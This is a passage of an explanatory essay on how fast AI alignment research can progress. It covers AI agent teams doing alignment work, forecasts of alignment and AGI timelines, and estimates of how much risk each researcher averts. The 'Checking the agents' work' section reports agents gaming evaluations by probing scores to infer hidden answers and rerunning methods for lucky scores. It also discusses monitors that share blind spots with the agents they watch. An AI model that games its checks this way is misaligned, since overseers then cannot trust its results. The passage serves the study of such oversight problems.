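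Chen and colleagues add that they did not test whether the improvements survive further training, and that stronger alignment researchers might have done better. The rule against damaging the model's other abilities was also fairly loose, since it could miss a drop of about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

The results depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When one team worked against a single benchmark for prompt injection, its winning method closed 71% of the gap there, but only 2% on a second benchmark and −12% on a third. The agents had improved the score without fixing the problem. This approach also requires a benchmark, so it can't be used on failures that are too new or too rare to have one. If a failure appears only after an AI has worked for days, each attempted fix will take much longer than 30 minutes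 to test.

Chen and colleagues did not vary the number of agents on a fixed problem, but some of their results suggest that extra searching soon stops helping. In a separate run, twelve agents spent a week improving a larger model on ten safety problems at once. They found their best method 80 hours before the end, and the next 112 submissions did no better. In the main study, a middling method for prompt injection produced 94% of the winning method's improvement in simulated conversations. This second result is weak evidence, because the study compared methods this way for only two failures, with four methods each.

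### Teams of up to 100 agents

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the one Trammell proposed for measuring his ceiling on parallel research. They chose 12 tasks that a computer can score, from writing code for graphics processors to formalising a proof, let each agent work for 12 hours, and counted only the best result.

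When the agents worked separately, 50 of them achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 achieved. A single team of 100 sharing a forum did worse than a team of 64 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried both. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on ten of the 12 tasks, scoring 27% higher on average across all 12, and beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30%.

If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

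expected best of N attempts = μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is about 1.54 for ten attempts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. These are the results for one machine-learning task, scored out of 100.

| Arrangement | Attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Predicted best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agents working alone | 100 | 52.1 | 11.8 | 81.7 |
| Ten teams of ten | 10 | 79.0 | 8.5 | 92.1 |
| 1,000 agents working alone | 1,000 | 52.1 | 11.8 | 90.3 |

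On these figures, 100 agents that share their findings in small groups achieve more than 1,000 agents working alone. On nine of the 12 tasks, the formula correctly predicted whether lone agents or teams of ten would do better. Its predictions were poor where scores were far from a bell curve.

For this model and these tasks, one team with one forum reached Trammell's ceiling somewhere below 100 agents, and dividing the team was enough to raise it. Nobody knows where the ceiling is for thousands of agents, or for alignment research.

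Shared records can also hold agents back. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, divided a fixed budget among four agents, which helped on three of four tasks. Progress then slowed because the agents made smaller and smaller changes as their history of past attempts grew. The researchers tried deleting everything except the best solution and restarting from it. On a programming contest, the next 30 proposals from each agent in a team then improved the best score by 9.2%, compared with 1.4% when the team kept its history. Soares suspected that human fields need newcomers for a similar reason.

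Agents also duplicate work, as researchers do. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), two agents with shared notes tried the same idea about two minutes apart, because the notes listed what other agents had finished but not what they planned to try next. Dividing up the work helps. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), teams that shared experience and had specialised roles wrote code that ran with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than code from agents exploring independently.

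How much extra agents help also depends on the task. *ENPIRE* (2026) reports that adding pairs of agents and robots drastically cut the time needed to find a good way of training a robot, since each pair could test a different hypothesis. In Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, teams of agents did much better than single agents on tasks that divide easily, but often gained little or did worse on more sequential tasks. If Soares is right, alignment theory is one of the more sequential tasks.

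### Research questions without a score

In all these experiments, a computer could tell the agents how well they were doing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without that feedback. The study took its questions from two unpublished papers under submission to a leading AI conference, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble its training data. For each paper's central question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for the language model, and graphics processors for its experiments. The original authors then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

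The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. The authors liked the agents' literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents began with ambitious ideas and dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Neither agent changed its basic approach after the first ten hours, and both left more than half of their language-model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

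These are the faults that would matter most in work on the hard parts of alignment. If agents abandon good ideas after one poor test, the field loses real solutions, and running a thousand agents with the same habit doesn't help because they will all abandon those ideas. More patient agents might do better. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same faults, but they plan further tests with newer models.

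The study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Still, both rejections were clear, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance.

Other evidence suggests a division of labour between agents and people. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes twelve weeks of automated research on two commercial systems. On one of them, an agent made more than 150 attempts and established that two goals conflicted. A person then designed a way round the conflict that the agent could not have proposed. If alignment research works like this, agents would quickly find the limits of each approach, but people would still have to think of the next one.

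### Many copies of the same researcher

A thousand copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. Trammell thinks this is a severe limitation at present. He suggests that Einstein and the physicist Niels Bohr together may have advanced quantum theory faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. If so, a thousand agents may amount to only a handful of independent attempts.

The August study supports him. In it, 98% of the methods agents proposed for sycophancy used the same published technique, as did 95% of those for power seeking. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that took 104 hours to train a small model to the level of its maker's finished version. The clearest limit on their work was how little their ideas varied.

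Giving each agent a different starting point is an obvious remedy, but the two Anthropic studies reached different conclusions about whether it works. Wen and colleagues compared nine agents that were each assigned a different direction with nine that chose their own. The agents with assigned directions improved faster and ended higher, while the others soon settled on a few directions.

Chen and colleagues tried something similar on jailbreaks. Some teams of five agents began with five different human ideas, some with one shared idea, and some with none. The researchers measured the variety of each team's proposals in bits. A team that spreads its proposals equally over m kinds of method has log₂ m bits of variety, so eight kinds give 3 bits.

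| | Variety | Equivalent number of equally used methods |
|---|---|---|
| Five different ideas, at the start | 1.9 bits | 3.7 |
| One shared idea, at the start | 1.5 bits | 2.8 |
| All teams, in the second half | about 0.4 bits | 1.3 |

The extra variety disappeared within about 20 proposals, and the teams that began with human ideas did no better than the others. Chen and colleagues ran each kind of team seven times, so their result is less likely to be luck than one based on a single team of each kind. But the problems were different too. If researchers have already published a method that works on jailbreaks, agents lose little by all choosing it, whereas on an unsolved problem they could all choose the same dead end.

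Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human ones, because people can reshape an artificial neural network far more easily than a brain. Developers could train copies of a model on different material, or let them learn from different experience, until they thought differently. Neither Anthropic study tested this, since all the agents in a team were copies of one model with different instructions. An experiment could compare ten copies of one model with ten differently trained models on a problem where the standard method is known to fail. Companies would have to want such variety, though, and a single excellent model is easier to sell than a group of unusual ones.

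### Checking the agents' work

The most serious objection to the proposal is that people might be unable to tell good alignment work from bad. A misaligned agent could produce research that looks sound but leaves the next system also misaligned. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents' unintentional mistakes would be dangerous even without sabotage. Much of alignment research consists of vague tasks on which human judgment is unreliable. If agents make systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, people will be confident that they have aligned a system when they haven't. That is worse than finding no solution, because people who know they have failed can still decide not to build the system.

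Defenders reply that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as when a proof that took years to find can be followed in an afternoon. Wen and colleagues said that they spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. AI can also help with the checking. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But both papers under review were bad, so the experiment didn't test whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

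Agents have already exposed ways that checking can fail. In the April study, they worked out some of the hidden correct answers by changing their submissions and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted the agents' tricks, and new ones appeared after the researchers patched the old ones. In August, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the 39 attempts produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's written reasoning still tends to reveal it, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

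The monitor and the agents were also the same model, Opus 4.8. If copies share blind spots, the monitor may approve the mistakes that the agents are likely to make. Larger teams could add another problem, since Anthropic's Alignment Science researchers have found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

Agents make it practical to run a thousand attempts, but they don't improve a poor test, and people still have to tell the real solutions from the false ones that pass it. The proportion of false solutions could even rise, because agents that see their scores will look for whatever passes the test.

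Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing good evaluations. If so, ten new researchers could still be useful, but they should do different work. For example, if they built a sound test for a failure that nobody can yet measure, thousands of agents could then work on that failure.

Theoretical work is harder to hand over this way. If an agent writes its proof in Lean, people can trust the theorem without trusting the agent. But they still have to judge whether the theorem's definitions describe a real mind and what people want from that mind.

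## How long it may take to understand minds well enough to align them

Forecasts of how long alignment will take range from a few years to well over fifty. Forecasters disagree partly because they mean different things by understanding minds "well enough". Wentworth wants a general theory that applies to a bacterium, a market and a neural network. Many interpretability researchers would settle for being able to read the goals of one AI system before a company releases it. Engineers might be content with tested methods that work without a theory.

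A general theory would cover systems that nobody has built yet, but it would probably take the longest to develop. People might learn to read one system's goals much sooner, though they would have to do it again for every new system, including systems whose thinking they can barely follow. A craft may be the quickest to develop, but people discover its limits when it fails, and they might not survive the first failure with a superintelligence.

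### Wentworth's plan and how its dates moved

John Wentworth is one of the few alignment researchers to publish a plan with dates and revisit it every year. In *The Plan*, published at the end of 2021, he gave his approach a better than even chance of working in time, with a median forecast of 10 to 15 years until AGI. He planned to first clear up basic confusions about agency, such as whether a bacterium has goals and how anyone could tell, and then build an AI that learns human values and pursues them. He doubted that engineers could get there by trial and error, because nobody yet knew what to measure and improving the wrong thing would not solve the problem.

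He hoped above all for a tool that could measure which concepts a neural network uses, which he thought would do for alignment what the thermometer did for the study of heat. Researchers could use it to measure whether a network has a concept of a tree, or of human values. He expected this or something similar to give the field a shared set of questions and methods within about five years, by the end of 2026.

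The date of AGI hardly affected what he worked on. He thought he would need only 18 to 24 months to turn the best available theory into something usable, so he would keep improving the theory until AGI was that close.

In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he revealed that he had privately estimated eight years for the whole plan, three for the core theory and five for making it work in practice. A year had passed and he thought seven remained. Theory had gone faster than he expected and practice slightly slower, which he admitted can be a sign that a theory is losing touch with reality. On the practical side, he and a colleague had tried to compute the natural concepts in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells that switch on and off, and basically failed. In a comment on the update, he guessed that human-level AI needed about one more breakthrough on the scale of the transformer,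 the design behind today's language models.

*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) explains the purpose of Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, which are concepts that many different minds would arrive at if they learned from the same environment. The standard example is a gas, whose molecules collide so chaotically that after a short time only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help predict what it will do. A superintelligence that is even slightly unsure where the molecules started has to describe the gas with the same few quantities as a physicist. If the things people want also correspond to shared concepts, researchers could find such a concept inside an AI and redirect the AI's planning towards it. Wentworth gave current training methods about a 10% chance of working without any of this.

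Wentworth's estimates became more pessimistic in 2024. He and his colleague David Lorell had spent three to four months trying to turn the theory into an image editor. The editor worked badly, they learned little from it, and they came to regard the project as a major mistake. Wentworth also largely gave up hope that the rest of the field would soon adopt a shared approach. He had allowed five years for that, and three had passed.

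| End of year | What his plan still needed | Time until AGI | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 years | 10–15 years | Better than 50% |
| 2022 | 7 years | 9–14 years | Slightly higher than before |
| 2024 | Work at three to four times the speed | About 10 years, or 2–3 | Below 50% |

The last row gives two times until AGI because Wentworth could not tell whether the new reasoning models would soon be able to improve themselves. He thought they probably wouldn't, and in that case he expected interest in AI to collapse within a year or so, but that collapse did not happen. He and Lorell had estimated that they needed to be three to four times as productive to be roughly on track. If that meant finishing in ten years, they had 30 to 40 years of work left at their existing speed. He thought such a gain was plausible, since working with Lorell had already made him about three times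 as productive.

By the end of 2025 the two had a mathematical account of some natural abstractions, which they called a major foothold. They were looking for the next foothold and described that search as wide open. They understood fairly well why certain concepts suit certain physical systems, but knew much less about how a trained network stores those concepts.

Several readers doubted this was fast enough. One thought Wentworth and Lorell had jumped from a few examples to a theory of all abstraction, when they should have studied particular concepts closely and generalised slowly. The same reader suspected concepts like love and humour depend on how human brains are built, so an AI might never form them by itself. Another guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to our understanding of concepts, and that most of the work still lay ahead. But that reader ranked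 Wentworth among the ten people who understand alignment best, so the complaint was about the size of the problem.

Wentworth's record is useful because he wrote his forecasts down and reported when they went wrong. He based his eight-year estimate on extrapolating his own sense of progress, and he expected the work to take longer. His record reflects only one person's experience with one approach, but it gives little reason to expect a complete theory before 2030.

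### Minds as too large for ordinary science

Benson-Tilsen thinks the theory will take much longer than Wentworth hoped. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, he writes that a mind is big, its parts depend on one another, and many of its features are unlike anything people know how to think about. Studying one measurable piece at a time is good science, but he thinks it is too slow to solve alignment.

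He compares the problem to ancient Greeks trying to reach the Moon. In this comparison, most agent foundations research is like the work of mathematicians following their curiosity, which would eventually lead to calculus, but only after a very long time. He thinks solving alignment within 50 years would take an approach nobody has found yet. He also admits that his view about which kinds of theory are promising is basically a guess.

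A reader of Soares's argument about serial time reached a similar range in 2022 by looking at how long fields take to mature. The reader thought the alignment field, then 10 to 15 years old, needed at least another 25 to 35 years to become even modestly mature, and knew of no group that had sped up this process.

Other researchers have discussed whether people could solve alignment in a hundred years if AI and methods of enhancing intelligence did not advance. One put his own chance of success at about 25%, even if he could build the field slowly and shape its culture. He did not think the best ten years of agent foundations research amounted to a tenth of the work needed, and he thought most people who had joined the field had avoided the real problem. If his 25% were spread evenly over the century, five years of work would give a 1.25% chance of success.

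Another participant was optimistic that a hundred years would be enough. In the previous decade, researchers had learned a lot about how neural networks generalise from old data to new, and about the algorithms inside them. They had done so with little money: total spending on AI safety over 20 years was probably less than one year's budget of the physics laboratory CERN, about €1.2 billion. A third participant pointed out that deep problems are usually solved by geniuses of the kind that appear a few times in a generation, by large groups, or by both, and that alignment has had neither. Low spending makes the slow progress less discouraging, but it doesn't show that more money would have produced the missing ideas.

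Benson-Tilsen would rather invest in amplifying human intelligence than in alignment research. He argues that if the problem is too hard for people alive today, smarter people would have a better chance. But highly enhanced adults are probably decades away, and they would then need time to do the research. Amplifying intelligence therefore helps only if AGI comes late or people stop it from being built, which he would prefer anyway.

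He also thinks funders neglect work that pays off slowly. Suppose everyone correctly believes that AGI will probably arrive within ten years. Each funder then supports the few highest-ranked projects, all of which pay off within ten years, and a project that would pay off in 30 gets nothing. Yet that project may be the best use of the next dollar, because AGI could still come late and nobody else is preparing for that. By the same reasoning, some of ten newcomers should work on slow projects, if they accept a large chance of being too late.

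### Reading the goals of one system

Amodei was much more hopeful about understanding a particular AI. In April 2025 he wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. But Amodei also thought that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. By his dates, companies might have such systems for years before they could reliably diagnose problems in them.

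Some interpretability researchers lowered their aims in 2025. Many had placed their hopes in sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can label. In March a Google DeepMind team reported that these features did worse than a much simpler statistical method at spotting harmful requests, and gave the technique a lower priority. In December the team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and toward narrower problems where researchers can check their progress. Nanda had argued earlier in the year that interpretability would not reliably expose a deceptive AI, but could still be one useful safeguard among several. Others in the field continued to aim for a complete understanding.

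Wentworth had offered an explanation for such disappointments in 2023. Interpretability researchers pick something easy to measure, such as a single neuron, and treat it as the network's natural unit of meaning. The neuron then turns out to respond to several unrelated things. Similarly, someone might describe a network as a decision tree, find that the tree has to be enormous, and conclude that the network is hopelessly complicated, when the problem is only their choice of description. Wentworth once believed evolved systems were too messy for people to understand, but changed his mind after learning how many recognisable patterns biologists had found in the networks by which genes regulate one another.

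DeepMind's result fits this explanation, but it also fits the view that neural networks have no tidy units to find. The two views imply very different timelines. If the right units exist, progress could be sudden once somebody finds them. If they don't, researchers will keep collecting methods that each work only for some questions and some models.

Work in July 2026 dealt with verbalizable representations, internal states a model can put into words. Reading these could help people supervise a system that does much of its reasoning in language. It would be less useful against a goal the system cannot put into words.

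Most of Amodei's range is still ahead, but Anthropic's 2027 target is little more than a year away. Even a reliable scan would only show that a system has dangerous goals. People would still have to find a way to change those goals, or decide not to use the system.

### Steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP

Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard AI safety might be. It runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo Moon landings and P versus NP (a famous unsolved problem in computer science), to impossible. Early in 2026, an alignment researcher estimated how many person-years each achievement on the scale took, and how far along it was after as much work as alignment has had so far.

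He estimated that people had put 3,600 to 27,000 person-years into alignment since 2001, with a middle value of about 10,000. This includes part-time researchers and some work on why neural networks learn at all. For steam engines he counted only work on safety, because people built useful engines long before they could keep them from exploding. For Apollo he counted all the rocketry that led up to it.

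| Problem | Total person-years | After 3,600 | After 27,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 | About 1870: good safety valves, thermodynamics unfinished | About 1895 or later: nearly or completely done |
| Rocketry up to Apollo | About 3.5 million | About 1945: the German V-2 | About 1954: an American successor to the V-2 |
| P versus NP | 6,000–60,000, a very loose guess | Unsolved after 3,000–6,000, three lines of attack ruled out | Not reached |

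He thought alignment was less advanced than steam-engine safety had been after the same amount of work, but more advanced than rocketry had been. In 1954, when less than 1% of the work had been done, only a few rocket engineers and science-fiction writers were talking about sending people into space. So he concluded that alignment was probably harder than making steam engines safe and easier than the Apollo program.

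Solving P versus NP may take no more work than making steam engines safe did, but few people can do that work, and they may need an idea that nobody has had. If alignment is like this, most of the person-years spent on it so far may not have brought a solution any closer. The researcher doubted that alignment is like this, because people usually make things safe by adding one precaution after another, as in aviation or nuclear power, and seldom by a single discovery.

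He also doubted that controlling a superintelligence requires a method too clever for the superintelligence to understand. He understands how the hormone oxytocin encourages him to love his family, and could perhaps have tried to free himself from it, but he never wanted to. A simple motive might work the same way on a much smarter mind. This is a reason not to give up, but the example is a human whose brain evolved along with that motive. He says that people will have to do better than evolution did and that nobody has found a safe way to test such a method.

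#### Estimates made by language models

The researcher got most of the inputs to this comparison by asking versions of Claude and ChatGPT to search for information and estimate the totals. Their estimates often differed. When he asked how many person-years had gone into AI safety, Claude gave 4,500 to 12,000 in one attempt and 5,300 to 8,700 in another, while ChatGPT gave 9,000 to 23,000 and then 12,000 to 26,000. He couldn't explain the difference, and considered whether one of them was deliberately distorting its answer. He used the lowest and highest figures from all the attempts.

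The bottom of his range, 3,600 person-years, is close to the amount of work that people at known organisations seem to have done already. If the 620 technical staff in McAleese's counts are the result of steady growth at 21% a year, they and their predecessors have put in about 620 / ln 1.21 ≈ 3,250 person-years. The top of the range is about eight times that.

The steam-engine total is harder to believe. It is 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, but it includes 500 to 1,500 boiler inspectors over 45 years, who alone would account for 22,500 to 67,500 person-years if they worked full time. Either most inspectors spent little of their time on safety, or the total is too low. If it is too low, steam-engine safety was harder than the comparison suggests, and alignment could be no harder than that.

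The most important number, the share of alignment work already done, came from the researcher's "gut" feeling, not from a model. The researcher guessed about 10%, or perhaps 20% excluding the laborious checking at the end. With 10,000 person-years spent, the total would be 100,000 or 50,000 person-years.

He based the 10% mainly on the past five years. Before language models, people worried that nobody could ever write down human values fully enough for a machine to follow them. Today's models have learned a great deal about what people value, though that doesn't mean they care about it. Researchers also used to fear that an AI would think in concepts too alien for people to communicate with it, but he considers that unlikely for a system that learned from human writing. He also thinks the field now has theories that make successful predictions about how models misbehave. All this assumes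 that a superintelligence will be a language model, resemble one or at least consult one. If not, much of the 10% may disappear.

One reader objected that a researcher today gets far more done in a year than an engineer did in the 1800s, thanks to better tools and faster communication. The researcher who made the estimate agreed, but replied that he had based it on recent progress, which already included those advantages.

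### How fast the field would have to grow

He then asked how much of the work people would finish in the next five years. If a field has always grown by 20% a year, its total output to date also grows by 20% a year. After five years, the field and its total output are both 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5 times as large, which takes alignment from 10% done to 25%. If growth rises to 50% a year, the field becomes 7.6 times as large, but its total output only quadruples, because most of the extra people arrive late.

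With a new growth rate g, the output after t years, as a multiple of all the work so far, is

1 + (ln 1.2 / ln(1 + g)) × ((1 + g)^t − 1)

| Growth per year | Size of the field after five years | Done after five years, if 10% done now | If 20% done now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 times | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 7.6 times | 40% | 79% |
| 100% | 32 times | 92% | Finished in about four years |

To finish in five years starting from 10%, the field would have to slightly more than double in size every year, and would end up about 36 times as large. McAleese's figure of 620 technical staff would grow to more than 22,000.

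The researcher thought growth of 50% a year was possible, since technology companies sometimes manage it. Applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose from 460 for the summer of 2023 to more than 1,220 a year later. Applications to another programme, MARS, doubled during 2025. He thought a lack of money limited growth more than a shortage of candidates or mentors did. But applicants still have to become researchers, and if johnswentworth is right that most people need about five years to produce anything useful, few of them would contribute sooner.

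If the field keeps growing by 20% a year, going from 10% to 100% of the work would take about 12.6 years, until 2038. A larger problem would delay this date less than one might expect. If alignment were as big as Apollo, the 10,000 person-years so far would be only 0.3% of the work, but the field would still finish in about 32 years if it kept growing until it was 350 times as large.

Ten extra people make almost no difference to this projection. Over 12.6 years they would add 126 person-years to a total of 100,000. By the end, the field would be doing that much work every two and a half days, so the finish would come only that much sooner. The projection treats every person-year as equal, though, and ten people could matter much more if they worked on something everyone else was neglecting.

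It also treats all the work as parallel. If some of the work has to happen in sequence, as Soares argues, no growth rate can guarantee a finish in five years. Even if none does, researchers duplicate each other's work. If doubling the number of people makes progress only 1.41 times as fast (λ = 0.5 in Jones's formula), the wait at the current growth rate doubles to about 25 years, until 2051.

The final stage of the work may be even slower. In the researcher's experience, the last fifth of a job takes far longer than planned, and people would want a very low chance of failure before they trusted everyone's life to the result. AI agents could speed up some of this work, but he did not want people to let them do it unsupervised.

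### How the waits compare with forecasts of AGI

In July 2026, the combined forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that a weaker kind of general AI would arrive in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. If alignment was 10% done early in 2026 and the field keeps growing by 20% a year, alignment will be about 16% done by August 2028 and 34% done by October 2032.

A panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 expected AGI to take longer. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, and the median among forecasters with an unusually good record was 2047. The definition is demanding, because AGI has to outperform a top professional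 in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

| Forecast | What people would have by then | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth in 2022, since abandoned | A theory that works in practice | End of 2029 |
| Amodei in 2025 | Reliable diagnosis of very advanced AI | 2030–2035 |
| Projection from person-years | Alignment of an early superintelligence | 2038 |
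| The same, with a lot of duplicated work | Alignment of an early superintelligence | 2051 |
| Soares's reader in 2022 | A modestly mature field | 2047–2057 at the earliest |
| Benson-Tilsen | Alignment by any approach known today | After the mid-2070s |

If AGI arrives around 2032, people will have what they need in time only under the most optimistic of these forecasts, which Wentworth no longer holds. Amodei's scan could be ready just in time or a few years late. If AGI arrives around 2050, the projection from person-years suggests that the work will finish well before then if researchers duplicate little of each other's work. If they duplicate a lot, it could finish before or after AGI arrives. AGI is not yet superintelligence, so people might have a little longer than these dates suggest, but nobody knows how much.

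The dates also partly depend on each other. The faster AI improves, the sooner people need a solution, but better AI may also speed up the research. Someone who expects a very capable AI in 2030 should probably expect faster alignment research from then on, if people can trust the AI to do it.

### Plans to gain time

Delaying AGI is an alternative to making the field grow faster. In the projection, a delay of about two and a half years achieves as much as raising growth from 20% to 50% for five years. A delay also helps with research that cannot be divided among researchers, which extra staff barely speed up.

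In *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over within a few years, proposed a way to get such a delay. Under the plan, the world would take roughly a decade longer to reach superintelligence. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the plan as a wish list and a road map, meant to show the best course the group could think of and what would happen if people followed it. The plan is therefore not evidence that governments will agree to such a delay.

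In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt sorted the possibilities by political will. In his Plan A, a strong international agreement largely ends the race and provides something like ten years. In Plan B there is no such agreement, but the US government takes the danger seriously, which gives the leading developers one to three years. In Plan C only the leading company cares enough to use its lead over competitors for safety, and that lead is less than a year. In Plan D even the leading company is unwilling to slow down much.

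Suppose AGI would otherwise have arrived five years after the projection starts in early 2026, and the field grows by 20% a year throughout.

| Greenblatt's plan | Time gained | Share of the work done when AGI arrives, from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A | About 10 years | All of it, with more than two years to spare |
| B | 1–3 years | 30–43% |
| C | Less than a year | 25–30% |
| D | Almost none | 25% |

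Only Plan A gives enough time for the whole job, and only if the work divides well. If researchers duplicate a lot of work, the field would be about 39% done after 15 years. Plan A would also bring far more money and people than the table assumes, so progress could be faster. If alignment depends on an idea that takes 25 years to find, even a decade is too short, though people could use that decade to negotiate a longer delay.

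The shorter delays are more useful to people who would accept a craft. Wentworth thought he could turn the best available theory into something usable in 18 to 24 months, and Plan B would allow roughly that much time. Whether the result would be good enough depends on how much theory exists by then, so there is reason to do slow research now even if nobody expects to finish it.

In Plan D, Greenblatt imagines perhaps ten to thirty people inside the leading company who take the danger seriously and have a small share of its computing power. Ten more people would enlarge the group by at least a third and might double it. The group would have almost no extra time, so it would have to rely mostly on methods developed beforehand.

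## Estimates of how much one researcher lowers the risk

Adding ten researchers to a field of hundreds barely changes when it would finish its work, but even a tiny reduction in the risk may be worth a lot. Several people have therefore tried to estimate how many microdooms, or one-in-a-million chances of existential catastrophe, one person averts by working on AI safety.

### Three models from 2023

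A calculation from 2023 used three models, which its author called extremely naive. It assumed that the existential risk from AI is above 20%.

The logarithmic model assumes that every doubling of the field helps equally. Let A be the total reduction in risk that a field of ideal size, M people, would achieve. A field of N people then achieves

A × ln N / ln M

and one more person averts about

A / (N ln M)

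With A = 20%, N = 350 and M = 100,000, one newcomer averts just under 50 microdooms. The estimate falls to 16 if N is the 1,100 people counted in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, or to 28 if N includes only the 620 technical staff. With N = 1,100, ten newcomers together avert about 157 microdooms, which lowers the risk by 0.016 percentage points.

The ideal size matters much less, because only its logarithm enters the formula. In this model, a newcomer does matter less if the ideal size is 10 million people, as one reader thought, but the figure only drops from 16 to 11. The formula breaks down for a very small field, where it implies that the first person ever to work on AI safety achieved nothing and the second lowered the risk by 1.2 percentage points.

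The linear model assumes that growth from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk by 10 percentage points and that each newcomer contributes equally, which works out to about 10 microdooms each. If the field starts from 1,100 people, the figure rises to 11, but only because the same 10 points are divided among fewer newcomers.

The Pareto model is about the people already in the field. It assumes that 350 of them together lower the risk by 10 percentage points, or 100,000 microdooms. Their contributions follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, with a tenth of the people accounting for nine-tenths of the impact.

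| Position in the field | Microdooms averted |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 14 |
| Median | 31 |
| 80th percentile | 106 |
| 90th percentile | 269 |
| Mean | 286 |

The mean is nine times the median because 35 people account for 90,000 microdooms, about 2,600 each, while the other 315 account for 10,000, about 32 each. The published percentiles probably come from a random sample, since a curve that followed the rule exactly would have a median of 25 and a 90th percentile of 118.

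Someone with no idea how good they will be should use the mean, since they might turn out to be one of the 35. But people usually know something about their own abilities, and they learn more once they start. A random group of ten newcomers would have a 65% chance of including at least one person from the top tenth. If it didn't, the whole group would probably achieve much less than one such person does.

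All three models assume a total reduction in risk, rather than estimate it, and divide it among people. Here are the results for a field of 1,100 if the assumed total is a tenth or a hundredth as large.

| Assumed total | Logarithmic | Linear | Pareto mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2023 (20% for the logarithmic model, 10% for the others) | 16 | 11 | 91 |
| A tenth of that | 1.6 | 1.1 | 9.1 |
| A hundredth of that | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.91 |

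The author concluded that every model gives at least one microdoom per person. If the total, A, were a hundred times smaller, none of them would, and nobody has evidence that rules out the smaller total. A also cannot exceed the risk. If the risk is 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, then A is at most 5% and the logarithmic model gives at most 4 microdooms.

### The average person and one more person

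An earlier estimate of the value of an AI safety career started from a similar guess, that the alignment community had a 10% chance of averting disaster in scenarios where AI would be misaligned by default and safety work could plausibly help. It then divided that chance by the expected number of people in the community. The author was choosing a career and wanted to know how far their opinions about AI would have to change before AI safety stopped looking valuable. They would have had to change a great deal, partly because the estimate put such a high value on the long-term future.

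A reader pointed out that the division gives the average impact per person, which is larger than the impact of adding one more person. A community of 500 would have much more than half the chance of success of a community of 1,000.

Suppose 1,000 people have a 10% chance of success and 500 would have had 8%. The average person accounts for 100 microdooms. The next person adds 29 if every doubling of the number of people adds 2 percentage points, or 18 if each person adds a fixed percentage less than the one before. The author accepted that the next person adds less than the average and added a correction of the second kind, based on a guess about what would happen if the community were half the size.

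The reader preferred to think in doublings of all the work ever done, adjusted for quality, and gave the example of a 5–10% relative reduction in risk per doubling. Known organisations have put in about 3,250 person-years of technical work, and the total will reach about 8,400 in five years if growth continues at its present rate. If the risk is 10%, someone who works for those five years averts four to nine microdooms.

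Another reader doubted that anyone could write down such a curve. This reader suggested that interpretability researcher Chris Olah might be a hundred times better than everyone else and still have no chance of solving AI safety alone, while a whole organisation might solve it. A curve with steadily diminishing returns would not show this kind of threshold, which Kitcher also described.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

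Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made an argument that gives one reason to use a logarithm. People often don't know how hard a problem is even to the nearest factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) sets out what follows from this uncertainty.

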